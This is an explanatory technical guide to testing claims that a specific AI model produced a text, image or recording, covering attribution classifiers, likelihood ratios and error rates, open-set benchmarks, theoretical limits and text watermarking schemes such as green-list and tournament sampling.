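# How to validate claims that AI-generated content can be attributed to a source model

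## What an attribution claim asserts

An attribution claim asserts that a specific AI model produced a given text, image or recording, and by implication that no other model and no person did. Many disputes over AI content don't involve such a claim, because the parties only argue about whether any AI was involved.

Most student cases are of that kind. Ali (2026), in *AI controversy costs Dubai student his place in master's programme*, reported that a Dubai court upheld a student's dismissal for using AI in a thesis. Cursor's *AI use in a thesis is not always fraud, highest court rules* (2026) reports that the Dutch Council of State cleared one student whose thesis contained AI hallucinations but was not as lenient with two others. Some universities have stopped using detection software, including Washington State University, which ended its contract for Turnitin's detector, according to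 Davis (2026) in *Cancellation of Turnitin AI Detection software and the Use of AI Detectors*. In publishing, the eventual winner of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize faced an accusation of using AI in May 2026. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the magazine Granta, which had published the story, investigated by asking the chatbot Claude. The accusation did not stand.

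The identity of the model matters when an organisation approves one AI system and forbids others, or when one AI company accuses another of copying its model. The alleged copying is usually distillation, or training one model on the outputs of another. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) covers a joint advisory in which three US agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models. Outsiders rarely see a company's training data, so a resemblance between two models' texts can become part of the case, as it did when the detector company Copyleaks compared DeepSeek's output with OpenAI's.

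### Detection, attribution and provenance

Detection means determining whether any AI made an item, while attribution means determining which model made it. Provenance is the recorded history that comes with a file, including what software created it, what edits followed, and who vouches for the record. A content credential, which is cryptographically signed metadata attached to a file under a standard called C2PA, provides this history without anyone having to examine the content's style. A paragraph pasted into an email has no such record, and an investigator can't infer anything from its absence about who composed the words.

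Success at detecting AI text does not carry over to identifying its source. Desai and colleagues ran detectors on 9,687 human-written documents. Pangram 4.1, a commercial detector whose maker employs one of the paper's authors, flagged none as AI-written, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon flagged one. When the researchers asked frontier models which lab's AI had written a text, the best, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, was right 60 percent of the time.

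The literature uses the terms detection, attribution and provenance inconsistently. *Authorship Attribution in the Era of LLMs* (Huang, Chen and Shu, 2024) separates detection from attribution to a particular large language model (LLM), and treats text written jointly by a person and a model as a third problem. *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution* (Radvand, Duenyas and Tewari, 2025) describes its subject as verifying provenance, although its method examines only the words of a text. It also uses the term detection for a test of whether a text came from one particular model or from anything else, which is a question of attribution. It is therefore safer to classify a test by the alternatives it compares than by its name.

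### What "model M wrote it" can mean

A claim that model M wrote a 600-word text, such as an essay or an opinion piece, needs precise definitions of both "model M" and "wrote".

M may stand for a provider such as Anthropic, a model family such as Claude Opus, a version such as Claude Opus 5.5, or one particular set of weights, the numbers set in training that determine what a model produces. A copy that a customer trains further on private documents has the same ancestry as the original but different weights. The evidence weakens quickly as the claim gets more specific. In a test by Desai and colleagues on 2,542 stories, news articles and op-eds from 34 models, Fable 5.2 named the right lab for 60 percent of the texts, the right family for 41 percent and the exact model for 11 percent. Among 1,792 texts from models released in 2026, it named the exact model once. It tended to name an older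 model from the same lab. Anyone who concludes from such an answer that a particular version wrote the text is claiming much more than the test supports.

A model family also changes as new versions are released. In *Who's Behind the Text?*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) define the source as a family, including its future versions, so GPT-3 and GPT-6 count as one author. They trained their system, ATLAS, on the oldest of four versions in each of five families. It chose the right family 99.7 percent of the time on new texts from those versions, 84 percent on texts from later versions, and 74 percent when the subject matter and writing instructions changed as well.

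Distillation makes the idea of a single source doubtful. Ko and colleagues also tested six models whose makers had openly trained them on outputs from GPT, Claude or Gemini. ATLAS assigned most of each model's texts to the teacher model. Two of the six were trained on GPT outputs but started from different base models, one from Alibaba's Qwen family and one from Meta's Llama family, and ATLAS assigned both to GPT. Their texts match OpenAI's in style even though OpenAI's servers didn't produce them. Evidence of distillation does not establish wrongdoing either. Toner (2026) told the US Senate that AI companies routinely distil their own models, as Google does to make its cheaper Gemini Flash series.

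The verb causes as much confusion as the name, because a model may have only outlined a text that a person wrote, or polished or translated a person's draft. Desai and colleagues count any human text that has passed through a model as AI prose, including a set of documents in which the model changed a median of 2 percent of the words. Pangram applies its "AI-assisted" label only above a certain amount of editing. The two definitions give opposite labels to a lightly corrected document, so the researchers left Pangram out of that comparison.

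"AI produced this essay" and "the student used Grammarly" are different allegations, and a student's record can depend on the difference. In *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ* (Marber, 2026), a professor ran a freshman's essay through Turnitin, got an AI score of 100 percent and reported that AI had produced the essay. According to the professor's report, the student said that he had used Grammarly, a writing assistant, but that the essay was no AI fabrication. His parents tried two other detectors, and both gave a 0 percent chance of AI writing. Nobody can tell from a score of 100 percent which of the two allegations it supports. The judge annulled the university's finding, largely because of how the university had handled the case.

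For the 600-word text, a claim precise enough to test would be that a model in family M generated all the wording and nobody rewrote it afterwards.

### Scores, thresholds and errors

Most methods give a text a score that rises the more it resembles the named source's work, then attribute the text to that source if the score reaches a threshold. Desai and colleagues, for example, had each detector estimate what share of a document AI had written and counted the document as AI-written if the estimate was 0.5 or higher. A higher threshold produces fewer false accusations but more misses.

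A confidence score is not automatically the probability that an attribution is correct. Fable 5.2 gave a confidence between 0.30 and 0.40 for 192 texts from the three largest labs, and it named the correct lab for 190 of them. Its confidence referred to the full identification, down to the version, so reading 0.35 as the chance that the lab was correct would have greatly underestimated its accuracy. With a different set of texts, the same mistake could just as easily overestimate it.

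A method's false positive rate is the share of content not from the named source that it assigns to that source. Its false negative rate is the share of content from the named source that it fails to assign to that source. In the table, the named source is Anthropic and the method is Fable 5.2. The counts follow from the percentages and totals in Desai and colleagues.

| Who wrote the text | Answer: Anthropic | Any other answer | Total |
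|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models | 297 | 2 | 299 |
| OpenAI's or Google's models | 0 | 674 | 674 |
| Models from eight other labs | 290 | 1,279 | 1,569 |
| All | 587 | 1,955 | 2,542 |

The false negative rate is 2 out of 299, or 0.7 percent. The false positive rate is 290 out of the 2,243 texts that Anthropic's models did not write, or 13 percent. Fable 5.2 answered "Anthropic" 587 times and was right 297 times, or 51 percent. That last figure depends on the share of texts that Anthropic's models wrote, which was about 12 percent here.

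### Closed and open sets

In a closed-set test the true source is always one of the listed candidates, while in an open-set test it may be none of them. Fable 5.2 had no list to choose from, but scoring it only on the texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google comes close to a closed-set test. It named the right lab for 971 of those 973 texts. For texts of 500 to 999 words, the range that includes the 600-word example, it was right on 299 of 301.

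The 99 percent accuracy covers only three labs, so it does not mean that an accusation has a 1 percent chance of being wrong. All 290 false attributions to Anthropic in the table came from the eight labs that the figure leaves out, many of them from newer open-weight models, which anyone can download. Fable 5.2 identified none of the texts from Kimi K3, a model by the Chinese lab Moonshot. It and the two next-best detectors attributed nearly all of those texts to Claude. Closed-set accuracy measures how well a method sorts texts when the author is known to be on the list of candidates. Nobody can guarantee that for a single disputed text, so the accused needs to know how often the method attributes texts to M that M did not write.

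The candidate list can determine the answer. In one experiment, Ko and colleagues gave ATLAS three candidates, GPT, Claude and Gemini, so it could not answer "Moonshot". It matched 85 percent of texts from Kimi K2.6, an earlier Moonshot model, to Claude. Fable 5.2 could name any source, and it named Moonshot for 77 percent of Kimi K2.6 texts. This is not a controlled comparison, because the methods and texts differed. Ko and colleagues were also measuring resemblance and did not claim that Claude had written the texts.

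One remedy is to allow "unknown" as an output. *Supervised Contrastive Learning for Few-Shot AI-Generated Image Detection and Attribution* (2025) describes a version for images that puts every picture from a generator absent from the training data into a single "unknown" class. The accuracy figure still covers only images from generators in the training data, and separate measures cover the others. Readers of an open-set study should check which items its accuracy figure includes.

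### Two hypotheses about the 600-word text

An attribution claim is a choice between two hypotheses. For the example they are:

- M wrote the text.
- Some other person or model wrote the text.

The second is too broad to test as it stands, because it covers both a first-year student and Kimi K3. Suppose M is Claude, at the provider level, and Fable 5.2 has read the text and answered "Anthropic". How strongly that answer supports attribution to M depends on what the accused says happened.

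Suppose she admits to using AI but says it was ChatGPT or Gemini. Fable 5.2 answered "Anthropic" for none of the 674 texts from OpenAI and Google, so that answer is strong evidence against her. If she says she used a model from one of the other eight labs, the answer is much weaker evidence, because the false positive rate for those labs is 290 in 1,569, or 18 percent. If she names Kimi K3, the answer is almost no evidence against her, because Fable 5.2 gives it for nearly everything Kimi K3 writes.

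She may also say that she wrote the text herself. The table has no row for that case because models wrote all 2,542 texts and the prompt asked which AI was responsible. The experiment therefore did not measure how often the method attributes a person's essay to Claude. Measuring that would require running the method on essays of about 600 words by comparable writers on comparable subjects. If she says that she wrote a draft and Claude tidied it, the first hypothesis also has to change, and the test needs drafts that Claude has edited.

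Radvand and colleagues specify the alternative in each of their tests. One test decides between two known sets of models, such as those an institution approves and those it prohibits. Another decides between a single model and any unknown source, human or machine, that is "distinguishable" from it. They prove that for both tests the error probabilities shrink exponentially as the text gets longer. For the unknown source, though, the proof covers only writers whose text differs statistically from the model's. That condition is most doubtful for a close imitation of M, such as a model distilled from it.

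In forensic science, the relevant population is the set of alternative sources that could have produced the item in a given case. Forensic scientists express the strength of the evidence as a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if M wrote the text than if a member of that population did. The detector's maker cannot fix the population in advance, because in each dispute it depends on which models the accused could use, what language she writes in, and whether she had help.

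## Attribution from style and word probabilities

Most AI-written text carries no watermark or signed record, so an investigator must work from the words alone. One method is to train a classifier on samples from known models and see which model's writing the disputed text most resembles. The other is to run the text through each candidate model and calculate the probability that the model would produce exactly those words. The classifier needs only samples of each model's output but, unlike the word probabilities, it usually doesn't lead directly to a likelihood ratio.

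### Classifiers trained on known models

To build a classifier, a researcher collects texts from each model on a list, labels them by source, and turns each text into numbers called features. A program then finds the combination of features that best separates the labels.

Some classifiers use very simple features. *MultiGhostBench* (Greco, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes one built on n-grams, which are short runs of consecutive characters or words. It uses three versions of each text: the original, one with a placeholder in place of every letter so that only punctuation, symbols and spacing remain, and one with only the words and no punctuation. Other classifiers are neural networks, such as the multilingual XLM-RoBERTa, that have already been trained on a large body of text and are then trained further to predict the source. These networks learn their own features, which are hard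 to identify afterwards. XLM-RoBERTa also can't process a whole book at once, so the researchers split each book into chunks of 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) and averaged the results.

The classifier gives every listed model a raw score, then converts the scores into percentages that add up to 100, with no share for "none of these". Suppose the list is GPT, Claude and Gemini, and their raw scores for a text are 2, 1 and 0. The usual conversion, called softmax, raises the number e to the power of each score and divides each result by the total, which gives GPT 67 percent, Claude 24 and Gemini 9. Now suppose the text came from Kimi K3 and resembles none of the three, so the raw scores are −8, −9 and −10. The percentages are the same, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores.

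This applies to any classifier with a fixed list, including research systems such as ATLAS and the classifier that Copyleaks used to compare DeepSeek's output with OpenAI's. The usual remedy is a confidence threshold below which the method names no source. Researchers choose the threshold on a development set, a small collection of texts kept separate from the training and final test data. This assumes that a threshold chosen on familiar texts will also work on unfamiliar ones.

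### Comparing a text's probability under two models

A language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next token and drawing one. Anyone with access to those probabilities can therefore take a finished text, read off the probability of each token given the ones before it, and multiply them to get the probability of the whole text, p(x). The products are tiny, so in practice people add logarithms instead. To compare models A and B on a text x, the score is

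log p_A(x) − log p_B(x)

A positive score favours A and a negative score favours B. If the score uses natural logarithms, e raised to the power of the score is the likelihood ratio for A against B.

Suppose two hypothetical models write identically except when they contrast two statements. Model A then uses "however" 60 percent of the time and "but" 40 percent of the time, while model B does the reverse. The rest of the text is equally probable under both models, so only these two words affect the likelihood ratio of A to B. Each "however" multiplies the ratio by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and each "but" divides it by 1.5.

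| Contrasts in the text | "However" in a typical text by A | Score | Likelihood ratio | Share of A's texts that score in B's favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 0.81 | 2.25 | 17% |
| 50 | 30 | 4.05 | 58 | 6% |
| 100 | 60 | 8.11 | 3,325 | 2% |

The score grows because each choice by A adds to it on average. A "however" adds 0.405 (the logarithm of 1.5) and a "but" subtracts 0.405, so the expected gain per contrast is 0.6 × 0.405 − 0.4 × 0.405, or 0.081. This is called the Kullback–Leibler divergence of A from B. It is never negative, and is zero only when the two models assign the same probabilities. In real text the divergence varies from token to token, but if A wrote N tokens and the divergence averages D per token, the expected score is N × D. Chance variation also grows, but only with the square root of the length. The standard deviation of the score is 1.26 at 10 contrasts, more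 than the expected score of 0.81, but at 100 contrasts it is 3.97, about half the expected 8.11.

A likelihood ratio of 3,325 strongly favors A over B, but it doesn't compare A with any other model. A third model that also prefers "however" 60 percent of the time would produce texts with the same ratio, and the calculation would wrongly attribute them to A.

The probabilities also depend on the prompt, which is seldom known for a disputed text. A 600-word essay is far more probable after a request for that essay than after no prompt. Researchers who generate their own test texts know the prompt, but an investigator usually has to guess it or leave it out, and a wrong guess may bias the comparison toward one model.

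Investigators may also be unable to get the probabilities they need. Radvand and colleagues note that anyone can get them from open-weight models, and that some closed services, including OpenAI's, supply them on request, but that Anthropic's Claude service does not. For Claude, an investigator would have to estimate each token's probability by giving the model the preceding text, drawing many next tokens, and counting how often the actual one appears. In the researchers' experiments, 1,000 draws per token gave nearly the same performance as exact probabilities in most settings. At that rate, a 600-word essay of about 900 tokens would take 900,000 draws.

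### A test with error guarantees

The two tests by Radvand and colleagues use this kind of calculation and need no training. Both use log-perplexity, which is the average negative log probability per token. A lower log-perplexity means the model predicts the text better.

The first test, which separates approved models from banned ones, computes the log-perplexity of the text under every model in both sets and attributes the text to the set with the lowest value. With one model in each set, the test uses the score from the previous example divided by the length of the text. The proof that the test's errors shrink exponentially with length assumes that the average divergence between the true source and each model in the other set stays above some minimum, and that every token has either zero probability or a probability above a fixed floor. The first assumption is restrictive because the guarantee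 weakens as two models become more alike. The second is mild because computers round very small numbers anyway.

To test it, the researchers took 500 news articles and 500 Wikipedia passages and had four open-weight models each write a 300-token version from the first 30 tokens of each text. They then tested each model against the other three. The false positive rate never exceeded 2 percent. The false negative rate was at most 4 percent for Llama 2, Falcon and Qwen, but the test missed 14 percent of Llama 3's news texts and 10 percent of its Wikipedia texts. The researchers attributed these errors to Llama 3's similarity to its predecessor, Llama 2, which was one of the models it was tested against.

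The second test, of model A against any other source, compares the text's log-perplexity under A with A's average entropy. This entropy is the log-perplexity that tokens sampled from A would have on average at the same points in the text. If the two values differ by no more than a tolerance t, the test attributes the text to A. It does not use a ratio because there is no known alternative model to compare with A.

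In the "however" example, A's entropy is 0.67 per contrast. Text by A has a log-perplexity of about 0.67 and text by B about 0.75, so a long enough text and a small enough tolerance separate them. But if A used the two words equally often, A's entropy would be 0.69, and each word would have a log-perplexity of 0.69 no matter who chose it. Even a writer who always used "but" would match A's entropy exactly. The guarantee against false attribution therefore covers only sources whose text differs from A's in average log-perplexity by more than some minimum gap, and a source can write quite differently from A without meeting that condition.

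The guarantee also needs a lot of text. The bound on the false negative rate is

2 × exp(−N t² / (8.16 × ln K)²)

where N is the number of tokens in the text and K is the number in the model's vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a tolerance of 1, the bound drops to 5 percent at about 33,000 tokens. For the 900-token essay it comes out at 1.8, which is no constraint at all, since no probability exceeds 1. A tolerance of 1 is already loose, because the bound on false attributions then covers only sources that differ from A by more than 2 per token. Halving the tolerance quadruples the length required.

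The test performs far better in practice than the bound guarantees, and Radvand and colleagues call their bounds conservative. With the threshold set so that at most 1 percent of human texts were misattributed, it recognised between 72 and 100 percent of the model's 300-token texts, depending on the model and the type of writing. Performance typically levelled off between 30 and 150 tokens. However, the alternative source in these experiments was always a human author. When the researchers had no access to the model, they scored texts with a substitute, assuming that language models resemble one another more than they resemble people. That resemblance makes it easier to tell AI text from human text, but harder to tell which model wrote it. A positive result is therefore good evidence that a student didn't write the essay herself, but weaker evidence about which model she used.

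### New genres, new models and new languages

*Who Wrote the Book?* (Shetty, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested classifiers under more varied conditions. Its dataset, GhostWriteBench, contains 325 English books, averaging 49,000 words, that ten models wrote using the same step-by-step procedure. The researchers trained each classifier on some of the books and tested it on three kinds of new material: books in familiar genres, books in genres that the classifier had not seen from the same model, and books by a model left out of training, which the classifier should not attribute to any model it was trained on.

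They also introduced a method called TRACE. It passes a book through GPT-2, a small and old language model, and records at each position either how highly GPT-2 ranked the actual next token or how uncertain its prediction was. It then pairs each value with the next one and plots the pairs on a 50-by-50 grid. The resulting density map is the book's fingerprint. TRACE attributes a new book to the source of the known book with the most similar fingerprint, or makes no attribution if that match is too weak. It doesn't need the candidate models' own probabilities, so it also works for closed models.

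Greco and colleagues followed this with MultiGhostBench, a set of 928 books by five models in six languages. The table gives macro-F1 scores on both collections for the models with the most training books. For each model, F1 combines the share of its texts that the method finds with the share of the method's attributions to it that are correct. Macro-F1 is the average of these scores over the models, and a perfect score is 1. Readers can't calculate from it how often a method would attribute a text to the wrong model.

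| Collection and method | Familiar genres | New genres | Unseen models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GhostWriteBench, n-grams | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.28 |
| GhostWriteBench, TRACE (entropy version) | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.58 |
| MultiGhostBench in English, n-grams | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| MultiGhostBench in English, XLM-RoBERTa | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.33 |
| MultiGhostBench in English, TRACE (entropy version) | 0.88 | 0.54 | 0.73 |

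Attribution accuracy usually drops less when the genre changes than when the source model changes. XLM-RoBERTa made no mistakes on familiar English material, but it usually attributed books from unseen models to one of the models it had been trained to recognize. Greco and colleagues suggest that additional training had made it overconfident.

The n-gram results are harder to explain, because the method nearly failed on unseen models in one collection and was nearly perfect in the other. MultiGhostBench has half as many models, and the 0.28 is an average over three uneven runs, with a standard deviation of 0.35. The perfect scores also come from few cases, since the English test set has only 61 books. Reading only one of the two papers would give the wrong idea of how reliable n-grams are.

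Part of the problem is the threshold. Shetty and colleagues also tested on an even mix of books by known and unseen models and measured how well each method's confidence separated the two groups. For a random pair of books, one from each group, the n-gram method gives the known model's book higher confidence about 90 percent of the time. Its confidence scores therefore help distinguish the two groups, but applying the threshold from the development set loses that information.

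The same thing happened when Greco and colleagues trained each method in one language and tested it in another. With the threshold, the n-gram classifier trained on Italian scored zero in all five other languages because its confidence never reached the required level. Without the threshold, it scored 0.96 on English and Spanish, 0.90 on Russian and 0.18 on Chinese. The researchers took the near-zero scores as a sign that the n-gram signal depends on the language. That seems right for Chinese, but in the other three languages the classifier sorted the books well and the threshold discarded its answers. Punctuation habits may explain the transfer, since one of the three forms ignores letters. N-grams trained on Russian did poorly everywhere even without a threshold, and TRACE mostly stayed below 0.5.

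XLM-RoBERTa transferred best, though unevenly. With the threshold, it scored 0.98 when trained on Italian and tested on Spanish, but 0.33 from English to Chinese and 0.30 from Russian to English. More training books sometimes lowered the scores. The average for the version trained on Chinese fell from 0.82 to 0.63, probably because it had learned patterns specific to Chinese. *Authorship Attribution in Multilingual Machine-Generated Texts* (2025) covers 18 languages and eight possible sources (seven models plus human writers), mostly in news writing. It also found that some existing methods can be adapted to several languages, but that their effectiveness varies widely.

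Shetty and colleagues also tested scoring that accepts any model in the right family. With only a few training books per model, a classifier called BERT-AA scored 0.04 on unseen models when the correct answer was to name no model, and 0.55 when naming another model from the same family counted as correct. With many training books, the same change lowered its score from 0.29 to 0.09. These classifiers evidently don't dependably recognise a family from one of its members.

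The entropy version of TRACE also rejected every book in a sample by ten human authors from Project Gutenberg, an online library of free and mostly older books. This result may not carry over to a student's essay, which is a different kind of text and much shorter. TRACE needs about 10,000 tokens before its performance levels off, and the 600-word essay has less than a tenth of that. Shetty and colleagues describe shorter texts as an open problem.

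### Code, images and speech

A classifier can learn to attribute code from features such as naming, comments and layout. Bisztray and Gruschka (2025), in *I Know Which LLM Wrote Your Code Last Summer*, assembled 32,000 C programs by eight models and trained a classifier on them. It distinguished GPT-4.1's programs from GPT-4o's with 97.56 percent accuracy, against 50 percent for guessing, and identified the right model out of five with 95.40 percent accuracy, against 20 percent for guessing. The first result is impressive because the two models are closely related. But both tests were closed-set, meaning that every program came from one of the candidate models, so they don't show how the classifier would handle a program by any other model. Programmers also rename variables, run automatic formatters and merge code from several sources, and each of these removes some of the features the classifier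 relies on.

Many image generators build a picture by repeatedly enlarging a small grid of numbers, which can leave faint, regular patterns. Viewers don't notice these patterns, but they appear as peaks when software breaks the picture down into spatial frequencies. An investigator can isolate the pattern by subtracting a smoothed copy from each picture, then average the remainders over many pictures from one generator and compare the result with the disputed picture. A classifier can also learn such patterns from labelled examples. Image attribution has the same fixed-list problem as text attribution, which the 2025 work on few-shot image attribution mentioned earlier dealt with by adding an "unknown" class. Apps that resize and recompress pictures can also erase the finest patterns, so accuracy measured on files straight from the generator may not hold for screenshots.

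In synthetic speech, the traces lie in the sound spectrum and come largely from the component that turns the system's internal description of speech into a waveform. In January 2024, a robocall using a clone of President Biden's voice urged New Hampshire voters to skip the primary. Cebrian, Abeliuk and Telle (2024) recount in *Can adversarial attacks by large language models be attributed?* that analysts at the security company Pindrop and at UC Berkeley traced spectral artefacts in the recording to the voice-cloning company ElevenLabs. The company replied that it could not comment on specific incidents. Its usage records would have been a good check on the attribution because they don't depend on the acoustics. A single case isn't enough to estimate an error rate.

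### The limit that overlap sets

The overlap between two sources, A and B, limits how well any method can tell their texts apart. The total variation distance between A and B is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to any one set of texts. Any attribution rule defines a set of texts that it attributes to A. Its true positive rate is the probability that a text by A falls in that set, and its false positive rate is the probability that a text by B does. The true positive rate therefore can't exceed the false positive rate by more than the total variation distance.

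In the "however" example, the distance for a single contrast is 0.6 − 0.4, or 0.2, so a method with a false positive rate of 1 percent could recognise at most 21 percent of A's texts. The same bound, applied to people and machines, supports a well-known argument that detection must fail once models write just as people do.

As long as the two sources differ at all, the distance between them grows with the amount of text. In the example it is 0.47 for ten contrasts, 0.84 for fifty and 0.96 for a hundred. Radvand and colleagues credit Chakraborty and colleagues (2023) with showing that detection becomes possible given enough samples. But an investigator can't lengthen a 600-word essay, and pooling ten of a student's essays helps only if they all came from the same source, which is often part of the dispute.

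The benefit of a longer text depends on the divergence between the sources. Radvand and colleagues show that if both sources draw every token independently from fixed probabilities, the two error rates of any test add up to at least half of e^(−N × D), where N is the number of tokens and D is the per-token divergence of the alternative source from the named one. For 900 tokens and a divergence of 0.01, that floor is 0.00006, which is negligible. If the divergence is 0.001, the floor is 0.20, so no test could get both error rates below 10 percent. A text of 10,000 tokens would lower the floor to about 0.00002. Real models don't draw tokens independently, but the example shows why a distilled copy can be impossible to distinguish reliably from the original in an essay and still be recognisable in a long report.

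### Whether the number of models makes attribution impossible

Cebrian and colleagues go further and argue that attribution is impossible in principle in most settings and infeasible in practice. They base the first claim on a framework E. Mark Gold published in 1967. An observer receives an endless stream of a model's outputs, in an order chosen by an adversary, and every possible output eventually appears. The observer has to settle on the right model after seeing finitely many outputs.

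If the list of candidates is infinite, the observer can fail to identify the source model. For example, one model might produce strings of any length, while the others stop at length 1, 2, 3 and so on. Any finite sample fits the unlimited model and infinitely many of the limited ones. Cebrian and colleagues compare this to fine-tuning, since somebody could train a model to produce exactly the texts in any given collection. With a finite list, the observer succeeds if each model is treated only as a set of possible outputs. But if the outputs have probabilities, the observer can fail with as few as two candidates, if both can produce the same outputs and differ only in how often they produce each one.

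Their example of two such models shows that the framework leaves out how often a model produces each string. Both models produce strings of the letter x of every length, but the first produces even-length strings half the time and the second does so one time in six. The adversary hides this difference by presenting each string once, in order of length. But anyone given ordinary random output could quickly tell the models apart. Each even-length string multiplies the likelihood ratio for the first model by 3, and each odd-length string multiplies it by 0.6. Twenty strings from the first model, half of them even-length, give a ratio of about 357.

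Cebrian and colleagues acknowledge that random samples could eventually reveal the difference. Their setting discards the frequencies on which all the methods in this section depend, so it is not the most favourable one for the investigator, although they describe it that way because the data never run out. A realistic counterpart to their adversary is someone who generates many versions and publishes the least typical one. This doesn't make attribution hopeless, but it is a reason to test methods on selected and edited texts, which can be done.

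If the set of candidate models is unlimited, it includes a model fine-tuned to output just the disputed essay. That model would assign the essay a higher probability than any real model does, and no analysis of the text can rule it out. It is implausible because nobody had a reason to build it, which is a judgement about base rates.

The practical argument starts with the number of models that could exist. Cebrian and colleagues took 359 language models and 112 datasets known by January 2025 and counted the possible variants if people fine-tuned each open model on at most one dataset. The count exceeded 30,000 and had been doubling about every six months. With up to three datasets per model, it approached ten million. Nobody has made most of these possible models.

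They then estimated the computing needed to check a text against all known models, which had about 22 trillion parameters between them. For a text of 100,000 tokens, the American supercomputer Frontier would need about 1.3 seconds. With a hundred times as many parameters, it would need about two minutes. Only mass surveillance would be infeasible, because checking everything that Americans generate in a year would take Frontier roughly 200 years. In a single dispute, the obstacle is closed models, which outsiders can't run, rather than computing power.

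In a dispute over one named model, an investigator needs a representative sample of the realistic alternatives, which is difficult to get but doesn't have to include every model. The likelihood ratio only requires an average over the alternatives, weighted by how likely each was to be the source in this case. If the dispute is about a student's essay, for example, ten thousand fine-tuned models that the student had never heard of carry almost no weight.

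Adding candidates makes even an open-ended search harder by less than the doubling suggests. In the first test by Radvand and colleagues, the extra text needed is proportional only to the logarithm of the factor by which the number of candidates grows. In the "however" example, about nine more contrasts would make up for doubling the list. This holds only if the new candidates differ from M as much as the old ones did.

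Many new models differ only slightly from existing ones, which makes it harder to attribute text to a single model. Suppose a company lightly retrains a copy of model M, and M diverges from the copy by 0.001 nats per token. A 900-token essay by M then has an expected log-likelihood ratio of 0.9 against the copy, or a likelihood ratio of about 2.5. The same essay might yield a ratio in the thousands against an unrelated model. If the student had access to both M and the copy, the essay can support a claim that a model from this family wrote it, but can hardly show which one.

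## Attribution from watermarks and signed metadata

Two models with nearly the same style are much easier to tell apart if their providers mark the output. The mark can be a watermark, which is a statistical pattern that a detector finds with a secret key, or a signed content credential. Both need the provider's cooperation, because the provider has to add the mark when the model produces the content and, for text, usually also decides who may look for it.

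### Writing and reading a green-list watermark

Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, describe a simple way to mark text. Each time the model is about to choose a token, the software takes three steps:

1. It feeds the previous token into a hash function, which turns any input into a fixed but random-looking number.
2. It uses that number to split the vocabulary at random into a "green" list, which holds a share γ of the tokens, and a "red" list, which holds the rest.
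3. It adds a constant δ to the model's raw score for every green token and then draws the next token as usual.

In the private version of the scheme, a secret key also goes into the hash, so outsiders can't reconstruct the lists.

Suppose a model has written "The weather today was cold and" and gives "grey" and "overcast" equal probability as the next word. If "grey" is green and "overcast" is red, a δ of 2 makes "grey" about seven times as probable as "overcast". The lists change with the preceding word, so "grey" may be red elsewhere, and a reader sees no general preference for either word. If only one continuation is plausible, as with the last word of a famous title, the model writes it even if it is red.

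A detector needs the text and the key but not the model. It repeats the hash for each token, rebuilds the lists and counts the green tokens. If the text has T tokens and G of them are green, the score is

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

The numerator is the number of green tokens above what is expected by chance, and the denominator is the standard deviation of the green-token count under chance. For a text of 200 tokens with γ = 0.5, the expected count is 100, with a standard deviation of √50, or about 7.07. If the detector counts 130, z is 30/7.07, or about 4.2. Kirchenbauer and colleagues use a threshold of 4, so their detector would report a watermark.

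They tested the scheme on OPT-1.3B, a small model from 2022, with about 500 texts of 200 tokens for each setting. With γ = 0.5, the detector found the watermark in 98.4 percent of the marked texts when δ = 2, but in only 76.7 percent when δ = 1. It mostly missed texts in which the model had little choice of words, such as an ice hockey report full of scores and times, or a passage the model had memorised from a news article. The detector flagged none of the human-written texts, but 500 texts are far too few to confirm the theoretical false positive rate of 3 in 100,000 at a threshold of 4.

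### What the p-value means

A z of 4.2 corresponds to a p-value of about 1.1 in 100,000. This is the probability that a text would score at least that high if its writer did not know the lists and each token had an independent chance γ of being green.

Repetition breaks the independence assumption. The pair "Barack Obama" gets the same colour every time, so an essay that uses it often can gain many green tokens from one random colour assignment. In an extreme case, the 200 tokens might consist of 100 different pairs that each occur twice. The 130 green tokens then represent 65 successes in 100 independent trials. The correct z is 3.0 and the p-value is about 1 in 740, roughly 120 times larger than if all 200 tokens were treated as independent. Kirchenbauer and colleagues recommend counting each repeated sequence only once, or making the hash depend on several previous tokens, since longer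 sequences repeat less often.

The formula is also an approximation. For 130 green tokens out of 200, it gives a p-value of 1.1 in 100,000, while the exact binomial calculation gives 1.3. *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) reports that the z-score produces more false positives in practice than it should. The binomial calculation is exact only if the software colours each token independently. The original scheme fixes the size of the green list, so the colours are slightly dependent. These discrepancies are small next to the effect of repetition, but a p-value as small as one in a billion depends heavily on them.

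A correct p-value is the probability of finding at least as many green tokens in the text if the writer knew nothing of the lists. It is not the probability that the text is free of the watermark, and subtracting it from 1 does not give the probability that the model wrote the text. To calculate that, an investigator also needs the miss rate and the base rate. A low p-value doesn't identify the writer either. A student's essay about chatbots will contain a real excess of green tokens if it quotes several paragraphs of the marked model's output.

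### Tournament sampling

The green list makes some words more probable than the model intended. SynthID-Text, Google DeepMind's watermark, can avoid this on average. Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, explain how it chooses each token:

1. A hash of the last four tokens and the secret key produces a random seed.
2. The seed gives every token in the vocabulary a series of values called g-values, each 0 or 1, with one value for each round of a tournament.
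3. The software draws candidates from the model's ordinary probabilities. For three rounds it draws eight, and the same token may appear more than once.
4. The candidates meet in pairs. In each pair the candidate with the higher g-value for that round goes through, and chance settles ties.
5. The winner of the last round becomes the next token.

The detector recomputes the g-values from the text and the key and takes their mean, which should be about 0.5 for unmarked text and higher for marked text. With two candidates in each match, every token keeps its original probability when averaged over all possible seeds, so someone who sees only one response and lacks the key cannot detect the watermark. Putting more candidates in each match strengthens the watermark but changes the probabilities.

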